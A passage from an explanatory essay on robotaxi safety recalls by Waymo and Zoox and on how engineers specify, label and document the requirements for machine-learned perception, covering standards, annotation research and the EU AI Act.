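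The perception system had therefore detected the hazard. It is less clear whether it had assessed the hazard correctly, since the danger depends on the water's depth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that driving into deep water adds 400 points to the damage score at full speed and 200 at reduced speed. Slowing down adds 5 points for the delay, and stopping adds 30 because another driver might hit the car from behind.

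| Action | Total if the software thinks deep water is 10% likely | Total if it thinks deep water is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going at full speed | 40 | 80 |
| Slow down and drive on | 25 | 45 |
| Stop | 30 | 30 |

The planner slows down and drives in when the probability of deep water is 10%, but stops when it is 20%. If the perception system gave a probability of 10% for water that was plainly deep, better weights would not be the natural fix. But if it gave 90% and the car still drove on, the planner must have scored stopping at more than 185 points, and the fault was in the weights. Waymo's phrase "potentially untraversable" fits both cases.

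The restriction to faster roads hints that weighing played a part. Stopping in a fast lane is more dangerous than stopping on a side street, so a planner would normally penalize it more heavily. However, water is also harder to judge in time at higher speed, so the restriction could also be a sign of a perception problem.

Waymo's interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This narrowed the operational design domain without changing perception or weights. The restriction can work well for forecast storms but does less for a burst water main. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report. NHTSA summarised the defect as software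 that may let a car slow and then enter standing water, but did not mention that the car had detected the water.

### Freeway construction zones

In spring 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in two regions, and Waymo reported both sets of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

The Phoenix events, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, were at least partly detection failures. The cars "did not recognize" ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

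On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under active construction. Waymo says the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. According to TTNews' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, the behaviour caused no collisions or injuries.

The two explanations joined by "and/or" can produce exactly the same manoeuvre. Suppose that staying in the open lane costs 20 points because of a slow truck ahead, and that the planner multiplies the penalty for a closed lane by its confidence that the lane is closed. All these numbers are invented too:

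| Fault | Confidence that the lane is closed | Penalty for a closed lane | Cost of entering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong priority | 100% | 15 | 15 |
| Poor recognition | 15% | 100 | 15 |

In both cases, the car drives between the cones to avoid the truck. An engineer could tell the two faults apart from the car's logs, though a roadside observer couldn't. The right fix depends on which fault occurred. Raising the penalty from 100 to 200 would keep the second car in its lane, since entering the closed lane would carry a penalty of 30. But the car would also start to avoid open lanes that only faintly resemble closed ones. Better recognition would solve the problem without that side effect.

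Waymo restricted freeway driving again while it looked for the root causes. It filed the report in June, before the remedy was ready, and updated it in July. The later version, also published by NHTSA, still has the same "and/or" but describes the remedy in more detail. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to allow more remote assistance, or advice from a distant human, after a car enters a construction zone.

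The update changed both recognition and priority, so faults in both probably contributed to the events as a group. But Waymo may have strengthened both after finding only one at fault in the Bay Area. It hasn't published a cause for each of the seven cars or said what the "other freeway hazards" were.

Shorter accounts of the recall leave out even some of this. NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), doesn't mention the wrong priority, so someone who read only the letter would probably look for a perception problem. TTNews attributes the Bay Area events to the wrong priority alone, which would probably lead someone who read only that report to look for a planning problem.

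Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but its cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the last three cars entered lanes marked off with cones, three days after Waymo had updated its software to "reduce exposure" to closed lanes. Wilkins also quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both detection and response.

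California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide. By late November it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The new incidents may have involved layouts that the June update didn't cover, though cones had also marked the closed lanes in May, so at least some of the cues had appeared before.

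### When an order disappears from view

Waymo issued a separate recall at the same time for intersections where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. In the collision that led to it, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

The car had evidently detected the officer and understood at least some of the directions, so this is a different problem from failing to recognise a hand signal. A planner needs to keep an order to stop in force after the officer disappears behind a van. If it penalises disobeying the order only while the officer is visible, the penalty drops to zero when the officer disappears, and moving off becomes the option with the lowest penalty. The order also has to expire, or the car will keep waiting after the officer has left. Developers have to choose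 how long it lasts, much as developers of tracking software choose how long to keep track of a hidden pedestrian. Neither news report gives Waymo's rule.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that started moving again before a school bus had switched off its lights. The report mentions features designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, so competing duties may also matter in this recall.

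### Smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the smoke hid the scene and no cones surrounded it. The car entered the smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed, and first responders put cones across two of the three lanes.

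A planner that sums expected damage can underestimate the danger of smoke. Smoke can't dent a car, so a low damage score for the smoke itself would be correct. But it may hide firefighters, hoses and vehicles, which add nothing to the sum while they are hidden. Designers need to add either a penalty for driving into space that the sensors can't see or a rule that keeps the car slow enough to stop within the visible distance.

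They also have reason to make the car ignore thin smoke. Exhaust and steam are common on city streets, and lidar can register them as solid objects. Filtering out these returns prevents needless braking, but it could also remove evidence of a fire. Zoox hasn't disclosed whether its software uses such a filter.

Zoox says the software "may not detect and respond to" heavy smoke. This would be true whether the software failed to detect the smoke or detected it but didn't respond. NHTSA is more definite in its letter, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), and says the software may fail to detect the smoke. The hard braking shows that the car eventually reacted to something, but that could have been the smoke, a fire engine or a person.

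Zoox reviewed similar events and concluded that this was the only one of its kind. It added operational measures to keep its cars away from active fires, and on 15 July it released new software to all 105 affected vehicles. Zoox says the update enhances an "existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so its engineers had considered smoke before the car reached the fire. The company hasn't published how dense the smoke had to be for the earlier software to react.

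## Why requirements for perception are missing

Engineers who build safety-critical software normally start from a hazard and work down to the code. Take an invented example, a car that could drive off with a door open:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A passenger falls out as the car moves off |
| Requirement | The car must not start moving while any door is open |
| Design | Each door sensor reports to the motor controller 50 times a second |
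| Code | If the car is stationary and any sensor reports "open", set the driving force to zero |
| Test | Open each door in turn, press the accelerator and confirm that the car stays still |

Engineers also record how each step follows from the one above it, which is called traceability. Programmers can use these records to check which hazard the line of code guards against before deleting it, or to find the line that should have worked when the test fails.

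ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics and software, relies on this chain. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard assumes a complete specification of each component, against which engineers can check every later step. Engineers can write such a specification for a door interlock, but for a pedestrian detector they can only state the requirement.

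### The dataset as specification

The hazard is that the car hits a pedestrian, and the requirement is to detect pedestrians. The next step should be to turn this requirement into rules that a programmer can implement, but nobody has a complete set of rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image. Salay and colleagues discuss the possibility that such tasks are "inherently unspecifiable". Engineers therefore collect labelled examples and train a model on them, and the dataset serves as the specification.

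A training set is a poor specification because it gives the right answer only for the images it contains. If none of them shows a person on crutches, nothing in the dataset requires the car to detect one, and an engineer can't tell whether the omission was deliberate. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) conclude in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a training set "is not an adequate substitute for a specification". They add that training doesn't count as verification, since its purpose is to make the model agree with the training set. Tests on separate images are a better check, but they share the training set's gaps if their labels follow the same annotation rules.

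Requirements also can't be traced to specific parts of a neural network. One line of code keeps the car still while a door is open, but the network spreads the recognition of pedestrians over millions of parameters, and an engineer can't point to the ones that handle people on crutches. Salay and colleagues note that retraining on slightly different data can rearrange the network's internal structure, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

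Rules capture human categories such as "pedestrian" only in part, so learning from examples may be the only way to build a detector. Salay and colleagues therefore don't conclude that carmakers should avoid learned models. They would drop the demand for a complete specification and require a partial one where possible. For example, if every pedestrian is less than 9 feet (2.7 m) tall, software can reject taller detections as false alarms.

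Even a rule this simple depends on other parts of the system. If the software overestimates a person's distance by a factor of two, a 1.8 m adult will seem to be 3.6 m tall, and the rule will delete the detection of a real pedestrian.

### An attempt to define "pedestrian"

Suppose a car must locate every pedestrian to within half a metre. Engineers can't test this requirement until they agree on who counts as a pedestrian. In *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (2019), Rahimi, Guo and colleagues proposed extracting a widely accepted description of such concepts and using it to find gaps in datasets and models.

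Rahimi and others carried out a full version of the idea, which Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) describe in *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*. They built their description from the way people use the word:

1. They searched books, online dictionaries and other sources for words that appear near "pedestrian" or have a related meaning. This gave 1,207 different words, of which they kept the 303 most closely related.
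2. They collected about 1.3 million tweets that combined "pedestrian" with one of these words.
3. A program grouped the words in the tweets into 30 topics, which the researchers named by hand. Another program extracted short statements, such as "bus hit wheelchair".
4. They joined the results into a network of 78 terms and 339 relations between them.

The network doesn't define a pedestrian in a way that an engineer could test against. Its topics include "collapsing bridge" and "Uber accident", which reflect what people tweet about rather than what a pedestrian looks like. Barzamini and colleagues ask whether someone riding, carrying or standing on a bicycle is a pedestrian. A person still has to decide that, because word associations don't provide the answer.

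The network is more useful as a checklist. "Wheelchair" had a strong association with "pedestrian", yet wheelchairs were absent from 80% of the five datasets of people and pedestrians that the researchers checked. They added 608 images of people in wheelchairs to a general image dataset, retrained a detector called YOLOv5, and tested it on 106 new images:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
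| Share of people in wheelchairs found | 0.872 | 0.943 |
| Share of detections that were correct | 0.153 | 0.764 |
| Average precision at an overlap of 0.5 | 0.249 | 0.934 |

The original detector already found 87% of the people, so most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Retraining also taught the model the test's labelling rule, which put one box around the person and the chair together. Part of the gain probably comes from learning this rule rather than from better recognition of wheelchair users. Still, the checklist exposed an omission that testing on the original labels would not have revealed.

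### What engineers say about their requirements

Two papers from one research project describe how companies work without complete specifications. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) covers requirements, and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) covers data, annotation and contracts. Between December 2021 and April 2022, the researchers held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, recruited through the Swedish car industry. Three companies made cars, one was a supplier and one annotated data. The researchers coded the transcripts by theme and discussed the results with practitioners at a workshop. Both papers use the same interviews, so they don't independently confirm each other.

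The engineers could often break a safety goal down to the level of a whole function, but they had trouble with the learned components. One divided a limit of one collision in a billion hours among the parts of the system. Another could estimate how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw boxes, because that depended on how other developers' software worked. A third thought it "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements" and expected to start with a rough set and discover the rest through testing.

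Some of the missing requirements were numbers that nobody knew how to choose. One interviewee wondered whether a detector that finds everything would be good enough if half of its detections were false. Another asked how to show that a dataset includes a wide enough variety of children, not just enough children.

Seven of the 19 raised traceability. When a finished function misses its target, they find it hard to tell which module is at fault, or whether the modules work individually and fail only in combination.

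Habibullah and colleagues also describe a common way to make a very strict requirement achievable, which is to divide it between detectors that use different sensors. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000. But shared annotation rules can make the misses correlated. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 500 belongs to a group that annotators left unlabelled for both detectors, and both learn to ignore that group. Both detectors will then miss the same pedestrian at least 20 times in 10,000, which is at least 20 times the planned rate.

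Heyn and colleagues found that inconsistent labels worried practitioners more than imprecise ones. One interviewee said that an object could have one class in one image and another in the next because "hundreds of annotation people have interpreted the specifications differently". Workshop participants also voted consistency the most important annotation problem, although it got only about five of the 31 votes (16%).

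Vague requirements also cause problems between companies. Carmakers traditionally send a specification to several suppliers and compare their offers. One interviewee described customers who required that the system never miss a pedestrian, which gives a supplier no feasible target for any component. Some carmakers now prefer partnerships in which both sides work out the requirements as they go. Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies accept this approach for data, but also specify the annotation process clearly and keep a traceable record of how they select data.

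Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, studied the requirements for annotation itself. They held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. These are probably the same interviews behind their list of 18 annotation problems. Here they identify five challenges:

| Challenge | Main causes | Consequences |
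|---|---|---|
| Rare or ambiguous cases | Little real-world data, annotators without the right expertise | System failures, rework, legal risk |
| Ambiguous rules | Unclear or overcomplicated guidelines, unclear images | Biased labels, disagreement that is hard to measure |
| Changing rules | New laws, technology and unforeseen cases | Outdated instructions, finished work sent back |
| Inconsistent rules | Ad hoc definitions, poor communication between teams and vendors | Labels that vary between annotators |
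| Limited resources | Small budgets, low pay, deadlines, poor tools | Fewer checks, skipped cases, costly corrections |

One expert saw a contradiction in asking for guidelines that are concise but cover every case. Guidelines often exceed 140 pages, and teams can still be unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Budgets also affect the rules in practice. One company cut its manual checks from 10% to 5%, and another expert said that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling the data properly at the start.

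The experts recommend testing draft rules on annotators, revising them after feedback, and involving annotators, tool developers and safety specialists before the rules become final. They also want a record of which version of the rules each batch of labels followed. The proposals are sensible, but Saeeda and colleagues did not test whether they lead to better labels or safer models.

Insiders' accounts are evidence that some choices go unrecorded, not just undisclosed. Saeeda and colleagues report that annotation teams often have to adapt to new rules without updated documentation. One expert's team couldn't trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. However, the researchers also describe companies with traceable, version-controlled guidelines, so practice evidently varies. The companies are anonymous and the researchers recruited them in Europe, so the interviews can't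 show what Waymo or Tesla records.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Without a requirement, a good test score can leave important behaviour to chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The usual measure of a model f is its average penalty,

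R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X is an input, Y is its label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. If many models have nearly the same low R, the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

A toy pedestrian detector shows how this happens. It uses two features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent: x₁ for a head and shoulders, and x₂ for a tall, upright outline. Its score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

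and it reports a pedestrian if s is above 0.5. Every pedestrian in the training and test data is upright and has both features, while every background image has neither. Any weights that add up to 1 therefore give perfect scores. Here are two such models:

| Model | w₁ | w₂ | Upright pedestrian | Empty road | Crouching person | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
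| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Two models score 100% on the same test. On the road, model A detects a crouching person, while model B misses the person and brakes for a signpost.

The random starting weights can decide which model the developers get. Since the two features always occur together in the training data, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. A run that starts with weights of 0.8 and 0 adds 0.1 to each and ends as model A. A run that starts with 0 and 0.8 ends as model B. Nobody chose to make the car ignore crouching people, so a record of every deliberate decision would not explain why it does.

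If there were a requirement to detect crouching people, developers would know to add examples of them to the training data. The weights would then have to satisfy w₁ = 1 as well as w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the only solution would be w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. D'Amour and colleagues likewise suggest that developers can steer a model towards the required behaviour without lowering its ordinary test score.

The researchers found the same effect in all the real models they tested, which covered computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Even changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights, affected the results of stress tests. These tests compare groups of people, change the conditions, or alter single inputs to see whether the answer changes. A mismatch between the training data and the real world cannot fully explain this variation, because it should make identically trained models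 all fail in much the same way.

D'Amour and colleagues' results are a good reason not to treat two versions of a detector as interchangeable just because they have the same score. However, they did not study a complete self-driving car, in which several sensors and repeated detections might hide some of the differences between versions.

### If a human can see it

Developers can write a checkable requirement without defining a pedestrian. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start from a particular hazard, a car that fails to stop for someone at a crossing, and argue that concrete safety requirements should guide the model's development. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human vision as the standard instead. Frost or blur that doesn't affect what people recognise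 in an image shouldn't affect what the model recognises either.

They first measure how much a change degrades an image. Their measure, Δ, is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image. Otherwise,

Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF is an existing estimate of how much visual information survives, with 1 meaning perfect quality. Using Δ instead of, say, a brightness setting makes sense because the same setting can reveal an object in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one.

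Hu and colleagues then define two requirements:

- **Correctness:** for all changes up to a limit t_c, the model's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
- **Consistency:** for all changes up to a limit t_p, the model must keep the answer it gave for the original image at least as often as it does for barely changed images. This check needs no labels.

About 2,000 people took part in the experiments that set the limits. They saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose between "car" and "not car". For the main dataset, the researchers applied each of eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, to 1,000 images. Five people judged every image, which gave 40,000 answers for the changed images and another 40,000 for the originals. The limit is the level of Δ at which human performance becomes significantly worse. For frost, it was 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for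 consistency.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The failures varied widely in size. One model's accuracy on low-resolution images fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. ResNet50 lost only 0.45 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added noise to larger images.

The second result is weaker evidence of a fault than the word "failed" suggests. Passing required 95% confidence that a model's accuracy had not dropped at all. The standard error for ResNet50 was 0.61 points, so the model would have needed a measured gain of about 1 point to pass. A model whose accuracy had not changed would pass only about 5% of the time. Allowing a small, stated loss would make the requirement easier to use.

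The consistency check revealed a weakness that accuracy alone did not show. When the researchers compressed the low-resolution images, one model ranked second of seven for correctness but last for consistency. It kept its original answer for 93.7% of the images, compared with 99.9% when the change was minimal. In a car, this kind of inconsistency could make the system repeatedly change how it classifies an object, as happened in Tempe.

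Both requirements compare a model with itself. Hu and colleagues give an example of a model that meets the correctness requirement although it is right on only a third of the images, both before and after a change in brightness. Similarly, a detector that misses half of all wheelchair users in clear weather could pass if it also misses half of them in frost. Engineers would need a separate requirement for the clear-weather score.

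The limits also apply only to the kind of image used in the experiment. The correctness limit for frost was 0.84 for the larger images but 0.61 for the low-resolution ones. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with its own cameras and with pedestrians instead of cars. The 2022 experiment covers only classification, although *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated an earlier version of the approach on an object detector. Human vision may also be too low a standard at night, when lidar can detect people whom a driver can't see.

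### Crash rates instead of documents

Some engineers would object that effort spent on specifying requirements goes into the wrong kind of evidence. Complete specification is impossible, and a company can write thousands of pages of requirements and still build a dangerous car. Licensing authorities test human drivers' eyesight and driving without asking them to explain how they recognise a pedestrian, and crash records show how well people drive afterwards.

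Another advantage of crash data is that they don't depend on the developer's class list. If a car hits a wheelchair user, the collision counts even if no annotator labelled a wheelchair. The data also cover combinations of faults that nobody thought to write down. And a crash rate adds up all the risks, whereas ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require companies to calculate a vehicle's total risk (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*).

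IIHS put Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and Understanding AI could link only a handful of crashes to Waymo's software. A requirements document could not provide this evidence, and a regulator would be wrong to dismiss it because Waymo hasn't published its annotation rules.

However, an average can improve while a particular fault goes unnoticed. Suppose human drivers would have 400 crashes over a certain distance and robotaxis have 128, which is 68% fewer. A new fault then causes 10 more. The total of 138 is still 65.5% below the human figure. Chance alone typically moves a count of 128 up or down by about 11, so nobody could find the fault from the total, even if all 10 victims were wheelchair users.

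Some faults don't appear in injury figures. Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains hurt nobody. Koopman and Widen cite 74 cases in which the San Francisco Fire Department reported interference from robotaxis. None was definitively shown to have caused harm, but a blocked fire engine can arrive too late to save someone who was never near the robotaxi. Eleven of these incidents happened around the small, disadvantaged Tenderloin district, probably partly because its emergency services are among the busiest in the country.

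Koopman and Widen point out that Waymo and Cruise used comparisons with human drivers as their main public argument for safety. But even if a collision like the one in which Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian happened once every 10 million miles on average, the highest rate in Cruise's estimate, a fleet would have a 61% chance of driving 5 million miles without one. NHTSA looks for specific defects and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall record.

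Rare events also need enormous distances. If a failure happens at a constant average rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in N miles is e^(−λN). Setting this to 5% gives

λ ≈ 3 / N

as the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet causes less than one death per 100 million miles, it would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Strictly, it would also need to use the same software throughout, and companies update theirs much more often than that.

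The same calculation shows where a written requirement can help. Suppose a car meets someone crouching in the road once every million miles, and engineers want to show that it detects at least 999 out of 1,000 such people. They need about 3,000 encounters without a miss, which would take 3 billion miles of ordinary driving. They could run 3,000 trials with dummies on a closed course before releasing the software, but only if somebody had thought to test for crouching people.

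## Ways of recording labelling and design decisions

A record of labelling decisions can range from a page about a dataset to a full safety argument backed by test results. Longer records can reveal more kinds of mistakes, but they take more work and go out of date sooner.

### Datasheets

The lightest method is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A dataset's makers answer questions about it in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues recommend that the makers read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they notice problems early. The makers should then answer each group at the relevant stage, skipping any questions that don't apply.

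*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) restates the datasheet questions about labelling. Dataset makers describe whether and how they labelled the data, and consider whether their processing could affect later uses. Their answers could reveal a mismatch between a dataset and a new user's needs. For example, one expert mentioned in an earlier section had worked with a US class list that had no trams. A European team that read this in a datasheet would know to add trams before training.

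A datasheet is too coarse to record most annotation rules. The answer "Trained annotators drew boxes according to a manual" can be true without specifying whether a bicycle's box includes the rider.

Dataset makers also tend to leave out the documentation most relevant to labelling and design decisions. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) measured how much documentation accompanies public datasets and found that the sections on uses and motivation were the most complete, while those on collection and data processing were the least complete and often missing altogether. The makers may have recorded their choices in private notes, so the gaps are evidence only that they did not disclose those choices.

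### Requirements for annotators

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes two more detailed documents. The first is a negotiation card, which the carmaker, its suppliers and the annotation firm agree on before anyone labels the dataset. The second is a set of short annotation requirements, each covering one situation.

Their worked example is an automatic braking system for city streets. The carmaker wants the system to find every road user. Its supplier needs to tell pedestrians from riders because scooters move faster, and the annotation firm struggles with reflections and partly hidden people. The card has six fields:

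| Field | Some of the decisions in the example |
|---|---|
| System and model objectives | Missing any road user within 50 m is a safety failure |
| Operating context and sampling | At least 10% wheelchair users, 15% e-scooter users and 5% children |
| Ethical and legal limits | Blur faces and licence plates before annotators receive the images |
| Tools, classes and hand-over | "Pedestrian" includes people pushing bicycles or scooters, and "rider" includes wheelchair users, who get an extra label |
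| Quality checks and feedback | Audit 10% of the work each week, and require annotators to find over 99% of road users |
| Control of the rules | The data team's leader approves every change, and each batch of labels carries the version number of its rules |

Filling in the card could expose a disagreement before anyone pays for labels. It could also help a developer combine datasets. For example, Peng and colleagues class wheelchair users as riders, but the full class name in nuScenes puts them under pedestrians.

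The card doesn't guarantee good decisions. If 10% of the road users are in wheelchairs, annotators could miss 9% of the wheelchair users, find everyone else and still reach 99.1% overall, so the batch would pass. But because the threshold is in writing, a reviewer can notice the problem and ask for a separate threshold for each group.

The data team then turns the card into individual requirements. These cover standard situations, edge cases, and exceptions for when annotators should flag or exclude data. Each requirement includes a reason and a test. For example, annotators must box the whole estimated body of a half-hidden pedestrian, including the feet, because the path prediction software needs the point where the person touches the ground. A record like this could prevent the doubled distance estimate in the earlier example of a person behind a parked car.

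Here is an invented entry for a person pushing a bicycle, using the template's fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | Consistency-1 |
| Scenario type | Edge case |
| Link to the card | Field 4, definition of "pedestrian" |
| Stimulus | A person on foot is pushing a bicycle |
| Context | City streets, day or night, on or off a crosswalk |
| Action | Draw one box around the person and the bicycle, and label it "pedestrian" |
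| Constraint | Keep the same class in every frame until the person gets on |
| Rationale | The person moves at walking speed, and the car must avoid the bicycle too |
| Acceptance criterion | In the weekly audit, at least 99% of such people have a box, and none changes class while walking |
| Visual example | A side view of the person at night |

Writing the entry reveals that the card specifies the person's class but not whether the box includes the bicycle. If the box excluded the bicycle, the bicycle would have no label, because both classes are for people. Training would then treat it as background.

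The entry could stop one annotator from choosing "pedestrian" while another chooses "rider". More consistent labels might also make a detector less likely to switch between classes, as Uber's software did in Tempe. They wouldn't stop a tracker from deleting a person's history after a switch, and the software's designers would need to separately record the decision to delete it.

Peng and colleagues evaluated their proposal against 18 annotation problems that Saeeda and colleagues had drawn from interviews. They broke the problems down into 44 root causes and judged that the card addresses 29 of them and the individual requirements address 18. They found at least one countermeasure for every problem, but none for some causes, such as tired annotators.

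This checks the template's design but does not show that it works, because nobody labelled any data with the template and counted the errors. Two of the researchers, Saeeda and Knauss, also helped compile the list of problems, so the template was unlikely to miss many of them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements may be biased. They report positive informal feedback from industry partners and plan to try the template in real annotation projects.

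### A safety case for emergency braking

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies rarely publish theirs. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) for the trained model in SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians on rural roads. They released the software as open source along with the safety case.

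They followed AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learning components that researchers at the University of York developed. It has six stages:

1. Engineers describe the component, where it will operate and which safety requirements it has to meet.
2. They turn these into requirements for the model, such as the share of pedestrians it must find at a given distance.
3. They write requirements for the data, explain why these are sufficient, and check the datasets against them.
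4. They train the model and record their choices.
5. They test the model on data kept out of training.
6. They put it into the complete system and test it there.

The method prescribes 34 documents and other items across these stages. Developers produce them as they work, so a reviewer can examine the data requirements before training begins.

The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevance means the images resemble what the system will encounter, and completeness means they cover the full range of situations. Accuracy concerns the labels, and balance concerns how often each situation appears.

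Suppose a team applies this to people pushing bicycles. Again with invented numbers, the links could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Safety requirement | Brake for any pedestrian in the car's path |
| Model requirement | Detect at least 99% of people pushing bicycles at 50 m |
| Data requirement (completeness) | Include 2,000 training images of such people, from all sides |
| Data requirement (accuracy) | Each box encloses the whole person and the bicycle |
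| Test | Find all of 300 such people in images kept out of training |

With 300 successes and no misses, the team could be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1%. If the model fails, the engineers can check whether the cause was too few images, incorrect boxes or a problem in training. A reviewer can also catch omissions that a datasheet for the same images might not reveal, such as a requirement that has no test or a test set that contains nobody with a bicycle.

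SMIRK is a useful worked example, but it doesn't show that a company could do the same for a robotaxi. It is only a driver-assistance system and runs in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. The simulator can also generate exact labels from the positions where it places pedestrians, so SMIRK avoids most of the problems of human annotation.

Peng and colleagues took details from SMIRK's safety case for their example but set it in the city instead of the country. Annotators must flag any pedestrian on a rural road or highway, and the finished dataset should exclude those images. This makes sense for a system that only works in cities, but SMIRK is designed to brake for those pedestrians. With a record of the exclusion, a developer considering the city dataset for a system like SMIRK would know that it has no suitable examples.

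### Industry standards

ISO 26262, the vehicle safety standard from the previous section, covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough. ISO 21448 requires engineers to look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, which might include a person pushing a bicycle in the dark. Gaps in training data can therefore count as safety problems even when nothing has malfunctioned.

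ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and is the most directly relevant to labels. It treats a dataset as a product with its own life cycle, from requirements and design to verification and maintenance. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in the US in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics for it to cover, including machine learning and its data.

Following these standards could reveal that nobody checked a dataset against the car's intended use. But developers still make the detailed choices, so two companies could both comply even if one draws boxes around the whole of a partly hidden pedestrian and the other around only the visible part. Compliance is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

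### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duties to record labelling decisions, but they don't apply directly to cars. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text with this year's changes. Companies that develop high-risk AI systems must have data management practices that cover annotation and labelling, design choices, assumptions about what the data represent, possible biases, and gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

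Companies also have to write technical documentation before they put a system on the market, and they have to keep that documentation up to date. It must include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the "main classification choices", and the labelling procedures. The Act mentions datasheets as well. A regulator could use the documentation to see that a class list had no wheelchairs and look for the developer's reason.

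The EU AI Act divides existing product laws into two lists. Its duties on data and documentation apply directly to AI in products on the first list, which includes lifts and medical devices. Motor vehicles are on the second list. For them, the Act only requires the European Commission to take these duties "into account" when it adopts certain detailed vehicle rules. A carmaker's labelling procedures therefore fall under such a duty only if the Commission writes one into those rules.

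The EU amended the Act through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which it signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and brought into force on 27 July. The amendments left cars on the second list and the wording on labelling unchanged. Their main effects here are:

- The duties for high-risk AI in products on the first list now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
- Machinery moved from the first list to the second. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, machinery law will now be the main route for regulating AI in machines, which include many industrial robots.
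- Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified documentation form.
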